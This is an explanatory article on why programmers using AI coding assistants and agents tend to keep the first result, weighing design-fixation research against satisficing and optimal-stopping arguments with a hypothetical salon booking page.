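# Overreliance on AI coding assistants: why programmers accept the first result

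## How people build software by prompting, and what counts as overreliance

An AI coding assistant suggests or writes code for a person, who decides whether to use it. It runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on text to generate text, including code, in response to a request called a prompt. Overreliance means accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong or unsuitable and a reasonable check would have shown this.

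People who build software by prompting usually keep the first program they get. They may ask for changes to it, often many, but they seldom ask for a different program to compare it with. There are conflicting explanations for this habit. The first result may keep people from considering alternatives, stopping early may be a sensible use of time, or the tools may show only one result. Some researchers doubt that experienced developers work this way at all. Weighing these explanations requires knowing what people accept, how they go about it, and which part of it counts as a mistake.

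### From a line of code to a whole program

When GitHub released its Copilot assistant in 2021, it could only complete code where the programmer was typing, within a single file, and could not run anything (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Programming by Chat*). *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes the August 2022 version. Whenever the programmer paused, Copilot suggested code, from the rest of a line to an entire function. The programmer could press one key to accept the suggestion, type something else to reject it, or use another shortcut to browse up to three suggestions.

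Editors such as Cursor, and later versions of Copilot, then offered chat, which let people ask for a change in ordinary words and get edits across several files. Coding agents go further by planning the work, editing files, running programs and tests, and returning a finished result. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) distinguishes agents from completion and single-turn chat because agents operate autonomously inside live codebases.

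Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had opted in to the recording. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed (saved to the project's permanent history). That share rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

In 2022, accepting an AI suggestion usually meant approving a few lines of code that a programmer could read in seconds. Accepting an agent's program means approving a database layout, a set of screens, a way of handling errors and hundreds of smaller choices. Most of these are defaults, which are choices the model and its platform make when the user hasn't specified anything.

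The extreme case is called "vibe coding", a term that the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy introduced in a post on X on 2 February 2025 (full text in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025). His idea was to "forget that the code even exists" by accepting every change, no longer reading the diffs (displays of the lines that a change adds and removes), and pasting error messages back without comment. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

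The term soon spread to almost any programming by prompt. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software author Martin Fowler's website, tries to limit it to building without looking at the code, and uses "agentic programming" for cases where a model writes everything but the programmer reviews the result. Baumann and colleagues count a session as vibe coding when the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, whether or not anybody read it, so their 41% does not measure unread code. In the sense closest to Karpathy's, vibe coding is building software mainly by describing what is wanted and judging the running result, with little or no reading of the code.

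### The prompting loop

Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, set out to watch the practice itself. They gathered 35 videos from YouTube and Twitch under the search term "vibe coding" and kept five, 8 hours and 27 minutes in all, that showed realistic projects with little editing and a running commentary. One project was a web application for job applicants with user accounts and payments. Another added features to a live gaming site. Across the videos the work went round in a cycle:

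1. Set a goal, or a part of one.
2. Prompt the model for code that achieves it.
3. Review the code.
4. Accept or reject the changes.
5. Test them in the running application.
6. Identify faults or things to improve.
7. Refine the prompt, or switch to fixing the code by hand.
8. Repeat until the goal is met, altered or dropped.

The programmers mostly skimmed the changes, looking at how much of the diff was green or red, picking out familiar function names and reading an occasional comment. One accepted a large batch of changes within two seconds. Another accepted code that was only "close", planning to fix it by hand, so accepting code at step 4 did not always mean approving of it. Still, everyone reviewed at least lightly, and one programmer often rejected suggestions that relied on functions that did not exist.

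Step 8 leads back to the program already on the screen. The cycle never includes asking for a second program and choosing between the two, and each round can make the existing one harder to abandon. Sarkar and Drosos call this "context momentum". In their clearest example, from another video, someone building an exchange-rate application asked for historical rates. The person wanted a range of dates but had not said so, and the model supplied a picker for a single date, which seemed good enough. Later the person explicitly asked for a range in another part of the application, but the new code still fetched one date. The builder blamed the earlier choice, which is plausible, but this is only one person's explanation of a single failure.

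The sample is limited because these people were performing for an audience, could all program, and worked in early 2025 with models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long overtaken. The videos show that the loop exists among skilled users, but they don't show how a person with no programming knowledge goes through it.

### How much people read and check

In *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied seven live-streamed sessions of people building software by prompting, which included 254 prompts over about 16 hours. They also studied 13 videos of people giving opinions on the practice. Two of the seven streamers had no formal training as programmers.

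The streamers worked very differently. V5, who was untrained, worked on a web project for nearly five hours without opening a single file. Of V5's 79 prompts, 43 contained a pasted error message, including 31 in a row, over an hour, that contained nothing else. V6, a professional, rejected changes five times and checked the output for 28 of 54 prompts. V2, also a professional, accepted every change but read the code, doubted the tests that the model had written, printed values from the running program and found a bug. A log of button presses might still make V2 look careless. Five of the seven streamers accepted every change, and two of those five read code. V4 never read any, despite being a professional.

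All seven accepted or refined the first output. Chou and colleagues found no general habit of asking for alternatives, and they interpret this as a sign of design fixation, a tendency to stay close to an early solution. By contrast, the maker of one of the opinion videos suggested running the same prompt in two tools and picking the better result.

Seven streamers are too few to show how common any of this is. Tang and colleagues studied 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to Cursor and Copilot. Requests to modify existing code made up 24.8% of messages, compared with 5.9% for requests to build something new. Developers asked the assistant to validate code or its results in only 4% of messages, but they can also check code without sending a message, by reading a file or clicking through an application. They reported something broken in 24% of messages, and in most cases this implies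 that somebody had run the program and looked. The study distinguishes 20 kinds of message but has no separate category for requests for an alternative version. The closest category, planning and advice on design choices, accounts for 7.8%.

People may compare some options before any code exists. Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 designers, engineers, managers and others for *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*. One interviewee described giving a model the whole problem and getting back a table of ranked strategies. Another said that once the AI returns something decent, "it feels good enough to move on".

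### A booking page, and three behaviours

Suppose the owner of a small hair salon asks an agent for a page where customers can book appointments. The agent returns one working version that shows a calendar, offers half-hour slots, takes a name and phone number and confirms the booking. The owner specified none of those details. The page also has a silent defect, which is a fault in code that runs and passes the visible checks. If two customers book the same slot at the same moment, both get it, and anyone trying the page alone won't notice.

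The owner can put the page online without checking it, or refine it by asking for the salon's colours or a list of stylists. They can also ask for a different version, perhaps one in which customers propose a time and the salon confirms it, and then choose between the two.

Talk of overreliance often runs together not verifying, refining the first result, and not comparing. Verification is any act that could reveal a fault, such as reading the code, testing it or running it on chosen inputs. Each of the three behaviours can occur without the other two:

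- An owner gets a page from each of two tools, likes the look of one and publishes it without making a test booking. This owner has compared and has refined nothing, but has not verified.
- Another owner tries both versions with two phones at once, discovers the double booking, still prefers the first page and has it repaired. Here the first result gets refined after both checking and comparison.
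- Had the first page been sound, an owner might have tested it just as hard, found no fault and published it unchanged, without ever seeing an alternative. Only the comparison is missing.

The streamers differ in the same way. V2 verified carefully but never asked for a second design, while V5 refined for hours without reading anything. V5's repeated prompts produced a series of attempts, but resending the same error message in the hope of a better fix is not comparison, because the person never chooses between two candidates.

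The behaviours also carry different risks. Without verification, the salon may double-book its customers. If it doesn't compare alternatives, it may end up with a page that works faultlessly but suits it less well than the propose-and-confirm version would have, and testing the first page won't reveal this.

### Overreliance, underreliance and calibrated trust

Research on how people use AI advice has standard terms for the first of those risks. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. For code, this gives four outcomes, since a programmer can accept or reject a suggestion that is either correct or incorrect.

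| | The person accepts | The person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right for the task** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The output is wrong or unsuitable** | Overreliance, if a reasonable check would have shown the problem | Appropriate rejection |

The condition in the lower left cell matters because some faults escape any check that a sensible person would make, and accepting those is bad luck rather than overreliance. Which checks are reasonable depends on the stakes and the person. A professional developer would routinely test two simultaneous bookings, while a salon owner may not know that they can cause a fault.

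Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the tool actually is on the task at hand. It can be judged only across many decisions, because an owner who publishes every page unread will still land in the upper left cell whenever the agent happens to do well.

The usual research designs for studying overreliance don't fit programming well. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice, and overrelies by dropping a correct decision for a wrong one. The salon owner has no page of their own to drop. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) instead compares the quality of the advice with that of the answer the person would have reached alone. By that standard, someone who cannot program could hardly ever overrely, since alone they would have produced nothing. Yet a page that exposes customers' phone numbers is worse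 than no page. Judging the output against what the task requires avoids both problems, but someone has to decide what the task requires.

### Why an acceptance rate is not enough

Toolmakers and researchers often report how much AI output people accept, because software logs it automatically. The figure depends heavily on when it is measured. Mozannar and colleagues, who studied 21 programmers using Copilot, point out that people may accept a suggestion just to read it with the editor's colour highlighting, or accept several lines in a row and judge them together afterwards. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that users of one early tool initially accepted 65.9% of suggestions, but the rate fell to 49.1% after the analysis excluded suggestions that users then deleted or heavily rewrote.

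Better timing does not cure the deeper problem, which is arithmetical. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are right, *r* the share of right outputs that a person accepts, and *w* the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts. Then

acceptance rate = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*.

Overreliance depends on *w*, the share of wrong outputs a user accepts, which can't be determined from the acceptance rate alone. If 80 of 100 outputs are right, a perfectly discerning user accepts only those 80. Another user accepts 60 of the right ones and all 20 of the wrong ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%, but the second user has caught none of the faults. In everyday work *p*, the share of outputs that are right, is usually unknown as well. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes more generally that counting how often people adopt advice measures reliance,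 but that it is harder to measure whether the reliance was appropriate.

In logs of agent sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of all agent-written code survived into commits. The figure was 65.0% where the agent wrote nearly everything and 55.9% where human and agent shared the writing. They note that the higher rate may mean that the code was closer to what users wanted or that users checked it less carefully. Better code alone seems an insufficient explanation, because an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 committed lines where the agent wrote nearly everything, against 0.15 where the writing was shared. But the developers were hardly passive. Across the Claude Code sessions, they interrupted the agent or pushed back on half of all prompts, and they did so about as often when the agent was writing almost all the code.

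## The case that the first result fixes the programmer's thinking

Chou and colleagues attribute their streamers' habit of keeping the first output to design fixation, which people often don't notice in themselves. On this view, a salon owner who has seen a calendar with half-hour slots starts thinking about what colour it should be and whether to list the stylists. A page where customers propose a time doesn't come to mind, so the owner has nothing to compare the calendar with and never decides against a second version. A cheaper tool or a free afternoon wouldn't change much, because the owner isn't trying to save effort.

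If this is right, coding agents might make the problem worse. A colleague's suggestion in a meeting is usually vague enough to leave room for other ideas, but an agent's first answer is a finished program with working buttons, and it can arrive before the programmer has thought about the design.

### The flawed coffee cup

The idea comes from *Design fixation* (1991), in which David Jansson and Steven Smith asked people to design a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable, spill-proof coffee cup. *Creativity and fixation in the real world* (Crilly, 2019) reports that some participants got only a written brief, while others also got a picture of an existing solution with deliberate faults, some of which contradicted the brief. According to *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, an online record of that task, the cup had to be inexpensive, durable and usable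 with one hand, and it could not include a straw or a mouthpiece.

Jansson and Smith then counted how often the example's features appeared in the new designs. For the coffee cup, they counted designs that would leak, designs with straws and designs with mouthpieces, according to 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), an anonymous outline of the paper on a Chinese mind-mapping site. According to the same outline, 31 mechanical engineering students designed the measuring cup, 15 in the control group and 16 who saw the example. Another experiment used 13 professional engineers from a large Texas company.

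Jansson and Smith found that people who had seen an example repeated its features more often than the control group did. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006) note in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* that this result held for four design problems, for experienced designers as well as students, and for faulty features. Crilly reports that participants repeated the faulty features even when told to avoid them. This matters for software because a common precaution is to tell users that the AI makes mistakes. If the result carries over to programming, a user could know about a fault in the first program and still build it into the next one.

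In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) later gave three of the same problems to 12 teams of master's students and found that teaching them about fixation reduced it. So teaching people about fixation may help even when warning them about a particular fault does not.

Seeing several examples instead of one doesn't reliably prevent fixation either. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) showed people three examples before asking them to sketch their own ideas. In all three experiments, their sketches were more likely to contain features of the examples than sketches by people who had seen none.

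An example's form seems to affect how strongly it fixes a designer's thinking. Cardoso and Badke-Schaub (2009), in *Idea Fixation in Design*, asked 24 industrial design students for a device that fetches a book from a high shelf. Eight students, the control group, got only the brief, eight also got a picture of a grabbing tool, and eight also got a written description of the same tool. The picture group produced 15 designs that clamped the book horizontally, arguably the tool's worst feature, while the other groups produced five each. These counts exaggerate the difference, because the picture group also drew more designs. Horizontal clamping appeared in 16% of the picture group's designs, 9% of the control group's and 6% of the written group's. On the researchers' combined measure of fixation, the written group didn't differ significantly from the control group (p = 0.92). Some students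 in the written group had skipped the text, one of them because "it limits your ideas".

A running program is more like the picture than the text, since nobody can use a booking page without seeing how it works. With only eight students per group, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that an agent's written plan would constrain people's thinking less than its finished page would.

The result that fits this view least well comes from *Design Fixation from Initial Examples* (Leah, Daly and colleagues, 2020), a large experiment with beginning engineers. Half saw an example solution and the other half first produced a design of their own, then everybody brainstormed for 30 minutes. The students who started from their own design stayed closer to it than the others did to the supplied example. Some of that closeness may be taste, since people tend to reuse features they like. Even so, a salon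 owner who sketches a page before opening any tool could end up more attached to that sketch than to anything an agent returns. Fixation can explain why people stay with a first design, but that doesn't mean AI makes them do so more.

### Other ways to end up with the first page

Several other habits would leave the owner with the same page, and people often use their names as if they were interchangeable.

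Anchoring means judging later information against the first information received, and adjusting too little. An anchored owner looks at a second page but sees it as a departure from the first. If only the first page has a calendar, the owner thinks the second is missing one, even though customers who propose their own times may not need it.

With sunk cost, the owner keeps the page because of the hours already spent on it, even though those hours can't be recovered. The attachment should grow with each round of refinement and be weak in somebody who has only just received the page. Sunk cost can also contribute to fixation, and Hallihan, Cheong and Shu (2012) mention an earlier argument that it does so when designers build physical prototypes.

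Automation bias is the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion over other evidence because it came from a machine. The bias should disappear if the owner learns that a nephew wrote the page instead of the agent. It can also occur when several results are compared, because an owner could ask for five pages and let the agent pick the best one.

Unlike all of these, fixation concerns what the owner can think of. But copying an example's features isn't always a sign of fixation. Perttula and Liikkanen describe two more innocent explanations. One is that the example is an idea people would have had anyway, which leaves them fewer obvious ones to find. In an earlier study of theirs, the half of the participants who got examples at the start covered significantly fewer kinds of solution than the half who got them after twenty minutes. The other explanation is deliberate reuse, where a designer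 keeps one part that works in order to concentrate on another. Programmers do this all the time, for example when they keep the login code while replacing the calendar.

### Fixation in software without AI

Software developers showed similar behaviour before they had AI assistants. Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve (2014), in *Requirements fixation*, ran a randomised trial with 42 participants who designed a software system from a list of things it should do. The list called these "requirements" for one group and "ideas" for the other. Judges rated the requirements group's designs as significantly less original (Mann-Whitney U = 116.5, p = 0.004).

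The U statistic comes from pairing every member of one group with every member of the other and counting who scored higher. If each group had 21 members, there would be 441 pairs, and a U of 116.5 would mean that the requirements designer scored higher in about 26% of them, compared with around 50% if the groups did not differ. That is a large effect for a change of label. The trial included no example to copy, so people can narrow their thinking before there is a first result, perhaps while they are still writing the prompt. However, the judges scored originality, which a booking page may not need.

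In *Cognitive Biases in Software Development*, Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues also report a 2020 field study of developers' ordinary working days. They sat with 10 developers at an American startup for up to an hour each, asked them to think aloud, and divided the work into 2,084 actions, such as reading a file or making an edit. They then labelled each action with any of 10 categories of bias that seemed to apply. One category, "fixation", meant not adjusting an initial assumption enough as new information came in.

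One developer was debugging a query that returned nothing. The developer was convinced that the syntax was wrong and kept changing it, without noticing that the editor had stopped colouring the code, a sign that the whole programming environment had failed. The syntax theory was the developer's own first guess, and no tool had suggested it.

The researchers labelled 953 actions (45.7%) as biased. Developers later undid, redid or discarded 79.6% of those, compared with about 31% of the remaining actions (calculated by subtraction). This looks like strong evidence that the biases did harm, though some of the association may come from hindsight. The people labelling the actions had the whole recording, and it is easier to call a decision biased after watching it go wrong.

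### An AI image generator as a source of ideas

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment with generative AI that is closest to Jansson and Smith's. Sixty people with some experience of visual design had 20 minutes to sketch as many chatbot avatars as they could. They all saw an example captioned "for reference only", a boxy robot with 14 features such as an antenna, a heart and a gripper. Twenty people worked without further help, 20 could use Google's image search, and 20 could use the image generator Midjourney, in the version current in May 2023.

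Two raters who didn't know the purpose of the experiment counted how many of the example's 14 features each sketch repeated. The researchers fitted a statistical model to these counts and estimated that a typical sketch repeated roughly 24% of the features without help, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. That is about five features with Midjourney and between three and four without help.

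There is strong evidence that people did worse with the AI than with no help, but not that they did worse with it than with image search, because the gap between those two is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. People with either kind of help also produced fewer sketches and less variety, though the drop in sketches seems to have been larger with image search than with the AI. Some of the damage may therefore come from looking at finished pictures while trying to think, whether or not an AI made them.

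Midjourney returned four images for every prompt, so participants had alternatives, though all four came from the same request. The score measured how closely their sketches resembled the researchers' robot, which Midjourney hadn't produced. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suggest that people carried the robot into their prompts, got similar images back, and sometimes became fixed on those images instead. In programming, a salon owner who asks for "a calendar like the one on my dentist's site" would start the same cycle. But the experiment stopped at sketches, and nobody had to build or use an avatar.

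### What programmers did with ten suggestions

Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, watched 20 programmers who had several solutions to choose from. They used an early version of Copilot that only offered completions and had a pane listing up to 10 suggestions for the same spot in the code. The researchers showed every participant how to use the pane.

Whether people looked at alternatives depended on what they already knew. When they had a plan, they used Copilot to type faster and checked its suggestions against what they had in mind. One participant immediately rejected a working approach because it used a loop where they wanted recursion. If anything fixed their thinking in these cases, it was their own idea rather than Copilot's first result. When people didn't know how to proceed, they explored alternatives. Fourteen of the 20 participants used the pane that shows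 multiple suggestions for this, and three always preferred it to single suggestions. One explained that "sometimes the first solution is not what I want".

Many participants used the list for more than choosing one suggestion. Five picked out fragments, such as the single line that declares a data structure in Java. Others checked whether the suggestions agreed. One participant who didn't know Python's networking library saw that all the suggestions called the same method, took this as a sign that Copilot was sure of it, and accepted the first one. Agreement among ten outputs of one model is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can all share the same mistake.

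But five participants found that the pane added to their mental load. One spent a long time working out how the suggestions differed and wished the tool would highlight the differences.

Barke and colleagues also report anchoring, but in only two participants. One believed that Copilot ranked its suggestions and that the top one must be closest to what they meant. The other studied the first suggestion closely and skimmed the rest. If the first was partly wrong, this person looked for others "that are like the first one" but got that part right. This fits anchoring, because the search stays tied to the first suggestion, but it is also a quick way to repair something that is nearly right. Overall, the study counts against a strong version of the fixation view, because programmers who were unsure did look further when the alternatives were one keystroke away.

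### Fourteen developers and 2,013 actions

*Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of these habits in work with language models. The researchers observed seven students and seven professionals for an hour each over video calls. The developers brought their own or open-source projects, used whichever AI tools they liked and talked as they worked. All 14 used a chat assistant at some point, most often ChatGPT. The researchers counted 2,013 actions, 808 of which involved a language model, for instance writing a prompt or pasting in the answer.

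They labelled these actions using a list of biases suited to the new way of working. They started with 239 biases from earlier research and Wikipedia, then worked with a cognitive psychologist to cut them to 90 and sort those into 15 categories. By this scheme, 56.4% of the actions that involved a language model were biased (456 of 808). For actions without one, the share works out at 43.7%. The paper's abstract gives 56.4% as the share of all biased actions that involved a language model, but the correct figure is 46.4%.

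The categories that matter most for accepting a first result look like this:

| Category | What it covers | Actions involving a language model | Later undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification | Taking what works now despite later costs | 156 | 29.5% |
| Suggester preference | Trusting a suggestion because it comes from an automated source | 102 | 21.5% |
| Fixation | Holding on to initial assumptions despite new evidence | 76 | 43.4% |
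| Resort to default | Keeping the default and not looking for alternatives | 0 | – |

Fixation was less common than the first two, but developers undid 43.4% of fixated actions, compared with 28% of their other actions involving a language model. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007).

The researchers give the example of a developer who pasted ChatGPT's code for reading a file into an online notebook, where programs run in separate cells. The cell produced an error. She blamed the notebook's environment, copied the same cell and tried again several times before she saw that the file path was wrong.

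She was stuck on a wrong diagnosis rather than a design, much like the developer in the earlier field study who kept changing the syntax. A second program from ChatGPT might have failed in the same way, since any program would have needed the right path. Zhou and colleagues' fixation category covers both kinds of problem, because it includes anchoring, the sunk cost fallacy and continuing with a plan after conditions have changed. They class automation bias separately, under suggester preference. The 76 actions therefore can't show how often a first solution kept someone from thinking of another.

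Another participant behaved more like the salon owner. He was building a dashboard and didn't want to deal with HTML, so he asked ChatGPT for a complete solution in Python and pasted it in without reading it. When it failed, he moved to another assistant, Phind, and did the same there until something ran without errors, seven minutes later. He tried several programs but accepted the first one that ran. Zhou and colleagues labelled this "suggester preference". An impatient person with no bias towards machines might have done the same.

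First impressions could also work against the tool. Another developer got a faulty answer from ChatGPT and then dismissed a later, correct one, saying it seemed to be "providing the same thing again".

### How well the numbers support the view

Before drawing up their own categories, Zhou and colleagues labelled the same 2,013 actions using the 10 categories from the earlier field study, in which developers worked without AI. The results count against the idea that AI has made developers much more biased overall. They classed 47.1% of actions as biased, compared with 45.7% in the earlier study. Developers undid 25% of all their actions, down from 52.9%, and 27.1% of the biased ones, down from 79.6%.

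The comparison is rough because one group worked at a single startup, while the other included students and often worked on side projects. Different people also did the labelling, and the newer study split the work into more kinds of action. The fall in undone actions could mean that the AI's code needed less correction, or that developers missed faults they would have found in their own code. An hour of observation is too short to show which explanation is right, since a silent defect may take weeks to surface.

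In the newer study, actions that involved a language model were still more often biased than the rest. This is also true under the old categories (53.7% against 42.7%), so labels made for AI don't fully explain the difference. But the statistical tests treated the 2,013 actions as independent, though they came from only 14 people. One person rerunning a broken cell can add several fixated actions in a few minutes, and several undone ones. Seven people account for all 76.

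It is also unclear whether the actions labeled "biased" were bad decisions. Developers undid 29.8% of their biased actions involving a language model and, by subtraction, about 29% of the unbiased ones. If the biased actions were generally worse decisions, the gap should be wider. The researchers assigned the labels from recordings and settled disagreements by discussion, without a separate measure of what a better decision would have been. A developer who sensibly took a quick answer to a minor problem could therefore be labeled as showing instant gratification.

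Undone actions are a particularly poor measure of fixation, because an undone action shows that the person noticed something and changed course. The salon owner who never thought of another kind of page keeps the first one for good and undoes nothing, so this measure would record less fixation as its effect grew stronger.

That may help explain the most surprising result, which is that observers never saw anyone resort to a default, under either set of categories. If the first result fixes programmers' thinking, this should be among the most common things they do, because every unread choice in a generated program is a default. Yet more than half of the 22 other developers surveyed by Zhou and colleagues said that such behaviour happens often or always. It seems more likely that the observers missed it than that it is rare and the respondents were wrong. Someone who never considers the length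 of a booking slot doesn't mention it while thinking aloud, so an observer has no action to label.

### Telling fixation from a decision to stop

Whether a programmer keeps the first program doesn't show whether it has fixed their thinking. A fixated programmer keeps it, but so does one who has thought of other designs and judged that none is worth the trouble. Showing them a second design doesn't distinguish them either. Both may look at it, one because the idea is new and the other because looking now takes no effort.

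An experiment would have to change something that affects one of these owners and not the other. The simplest option is to ask people what else the program could have been. Some would answer before seeing any result and some after, with chance deciding who does which. Two further changes would help:

| What the experimenter does | If the first result fixes thinking | If stopping is a considered decision |
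|---|---|---|
| Asks for a list of other possible designs | People who have seen a program list fewer kinds of design, and closer ones | Both groups list equally varied designs |
| Raises the reward for a program that suits its users | People ask for little more than before | People ask for more alternatives |
| Points out a fault in the first program, then asks for a fresh design | The fault tends to come back | The fault goes away |

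The list of designs is the most direct of these tests, but Perttula and Liikkanen's objection applies to it. People who have seen a calendar can no longer propose one as their own idea, so their lists will be shorter for a reason other than fixation. Before comparing the two groups' lists, the experimenter would have to remove from both any design that had already been shown.

The first program should also vary between participants. If half start with the calendar and half with the page where customers propose a time, any shared taste for calendars will show up in both groups. To rule out automation bias, the experimenters could tell some participants that a person wrote the program. To rule out sunk cost, they could give some a version that somebody else has already spent hours refining. Judges who don't know which program came first would also have to rate the final results against what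 the salon needs, because otherwise a good decision to stop would look the same as a bad one.

Even then, some cases fall between the two. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite a distinction between copying without noticing, brushing aside a new idea that came to mind, and deliberately refusing to explore, as a company does when it sticks to what it knows. Finished work can look identical in all three cases. Perttula and Liikkanen criticise earlier experiments for scoring only the finished designs, which reveal little about how people arrived at them. In their own experiment, with 16 engineering students, they also tracked whether each new idea consciously built on an earlier one. A similar record of the salon owner at work could show whether the owner thought of the propose-a-time page and dropped it, or never thought of it.

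## The case that taking the first adequate result is sensible

A salon owner who decides not to ask a coding agent for a second version of a booking page may be using their time well. The agent may need only minutes to produce it, but the owner then has to try it, work out how it differs from the first and decide which suits the salon better. If the first page already takes bookings, a better one may not be worth the extra work. On this view, stopping early is a reasonable decision by people whose time is valuable.

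### Good enough

The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He proposed that people set an "aspiration level", the least they would be satisfied with, then look at options one after another and take the first that reaches it. He later called this satisficing. Economic theory assumed that people compare all their options and pick the best, but Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this, or could, when a choice is at all complex.

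Simon's example is someone selling a house who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory, even though $25,000 is better than $16,000. One reason Simon gives for settling is that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. This doesn't apply to the salon owner, who can keep the first page while looking at a second. Another reason is that gains beyond a certain point may matter little, which could well be true of a booking page that already works.

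The aspiration level also changes. Simon expected it to rise when people easily find satisfactory options and to fall when they struggle. If so, people should become choosier as coding agents get better, and someone who was happy with any working page in 2024 should expect more now.

Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) review more than 60 years of research in *Satisficing* and argue that whether satisficing is rational depends on the situation. When people know the options and the odds, they can in principle calculate the best choice, and satisficing usually does worse. When they can't foresee what might happen, a simple rule can beat a complicated one. The review also reports that people in experiments tend to search too little to find the best option, but get close to the ideal stopping point if they can learn from experience, which someone building a first booking page doesn't yet have.

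### When another candidate is worth its cost

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, derived a rule for when to stop searching. In his model, Pandora faces closed boxes, each of which contains an unknown reward and costs a fee to open. She may keep the best reward she has found. If the boxes are all alike, she should open another only while the expected improvement over that reward exceeds the fee.

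Suppose that a program's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the current one scores *x*. A new program beats it with probability (100 − *x*)/100, and is then better by (100 − *x*)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives

expected gain from one more = (100 − *x*)² / 200.

Asking for the program, waiting for it and judging it all take time. If that time is worth 8 points of quality, the owner should stop at 60 or above, because 40² / 200 = 8. If it is worth 2 points, the owner should keep trying until a program scores at least 80.

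The stopping point is lower when the alternatives are similar in quality. If every program scores between 40 and 60, the average is still 50, but there is much less to gain from another try. The formula becomes (60 − *x*)² / 40, and the stopping points fall to about 42 and 51. The last two columns below give the average quality a person ends up with, after subtracting points for every program they looked at, including the first.

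| Range of quality | Cost of each program | Stop at | Chance that the first is good enough | Result of following the rule | Result of always keeping the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 8 | 60 | 40% | 60 | 42 |
| 0 to 100 | 2 | 80 | 20% | 80 | 48 |
| 40 to 60 | 8 | 42 | 89% | 42 | 42 |
| 40 to 60 | 2 | 51 | 45% | 51 | 48 |

Always keeping the first program loses almost nothing when programs are alike and hard to judge, but it loses 32 points when they vary widely and are easy to judge. Even in the top row, where judging is hard, a person following the rule would turn down 60% of first results. The seven streamers all accepted or refined the first output, which was therefore a sensible way to save effort only if they had good reason to expect that other versions would be much the same or hard to judge.

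The salon owner has seen one page and can't tell from it how much others would vary. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, faced the same problem when they applied Weitzman's rule to language models. Their software generates answers one at a time, scores each automatically and estimates the score at which to stop. It deliberately estimates high and stops once the best answer beats that estimate. On two sets of chat prompts, this matched the quality of generating a fixed number of answers while using 15–35% fewer. A related method, *BEACON* (2025), needs a few answers before it can determine whether to stop, and samples for longer when quality is less certain.

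Both methods suggest that someone who doesn't know how much the results vary should look at more than one, if only to find out. An experienced user may already know from earlier projects. But the software can score an answer in almost no time, whereas a person has to use the program to judge it. Even in 2022, programmers in a study by Mozannar and colleagues spent 22.4% of their time checking Copilot's suggestions and only 4.2% waiting for them.

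Faster agents therefore don't change the calculation much. If judging accounts for 7 of the 8 points, instant generation raises the stopping point only from 60 to about 63. Looking at several versions together can also be tiring, as some of the programmers who browsed ten Copilot suggestions found.

When the boxes differ, Weitzman's rule can favor opening a riskier one first. In his example, a company can research two projects but use only one. The safe project saves either 55 or 100, with equal odds, while the risky one has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The safe project is worth far more on its own, but the company should try the risky one first because it can still fall back on the safe one. The difference is small in this example (56.3 against 55.9). But an owner with a working page also has a fallback and little to lose except time, so an unusual design may be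 a better second request than another calendar.

### How much checking is worth the time

The same reasoning applies to verification. A check is worth at most

chance of a fault × cost of the fault × chance that the check catches it.

If there is a 10% chance of a fault that would waste 10 hours, and a check catches such faults 60% of the time, the check saves 0.1 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.6 hours on average. It is therefore worth spending up to 36 minutes on the check, or somewhat less if the repair also takes time.

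A second check is worth less than the first. If the first finds nothing, the chance of a fault drops from 10% to about 4%, so it is worth spending only 15 minutes on another equally good, independent check. Stopping after one decent check can therefore be reasonable.

People seldom know the catch rate. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reports of AI reviewers matched 56.7% of the errors the experimenters had planted. Using that figure instead of 60% reduces the 36 minutes to 34. But planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the chance of a fault is usually an even rougher guess.

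It also matters where the checking happens. In a preliminary test with one coding agent, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compared a verifier that examined every step with one that examined only the steps where the agent was finishing up, about 4% of the total. The agent solved 76.0% of tasks with full checking, at 2.32 times the baseline cost, and 76.6% with selective checking, at 1.29 times the baseline. The extra checking seems not to have helped. A machine did the checking here, but a programmer with limited time also has to choose what to check.

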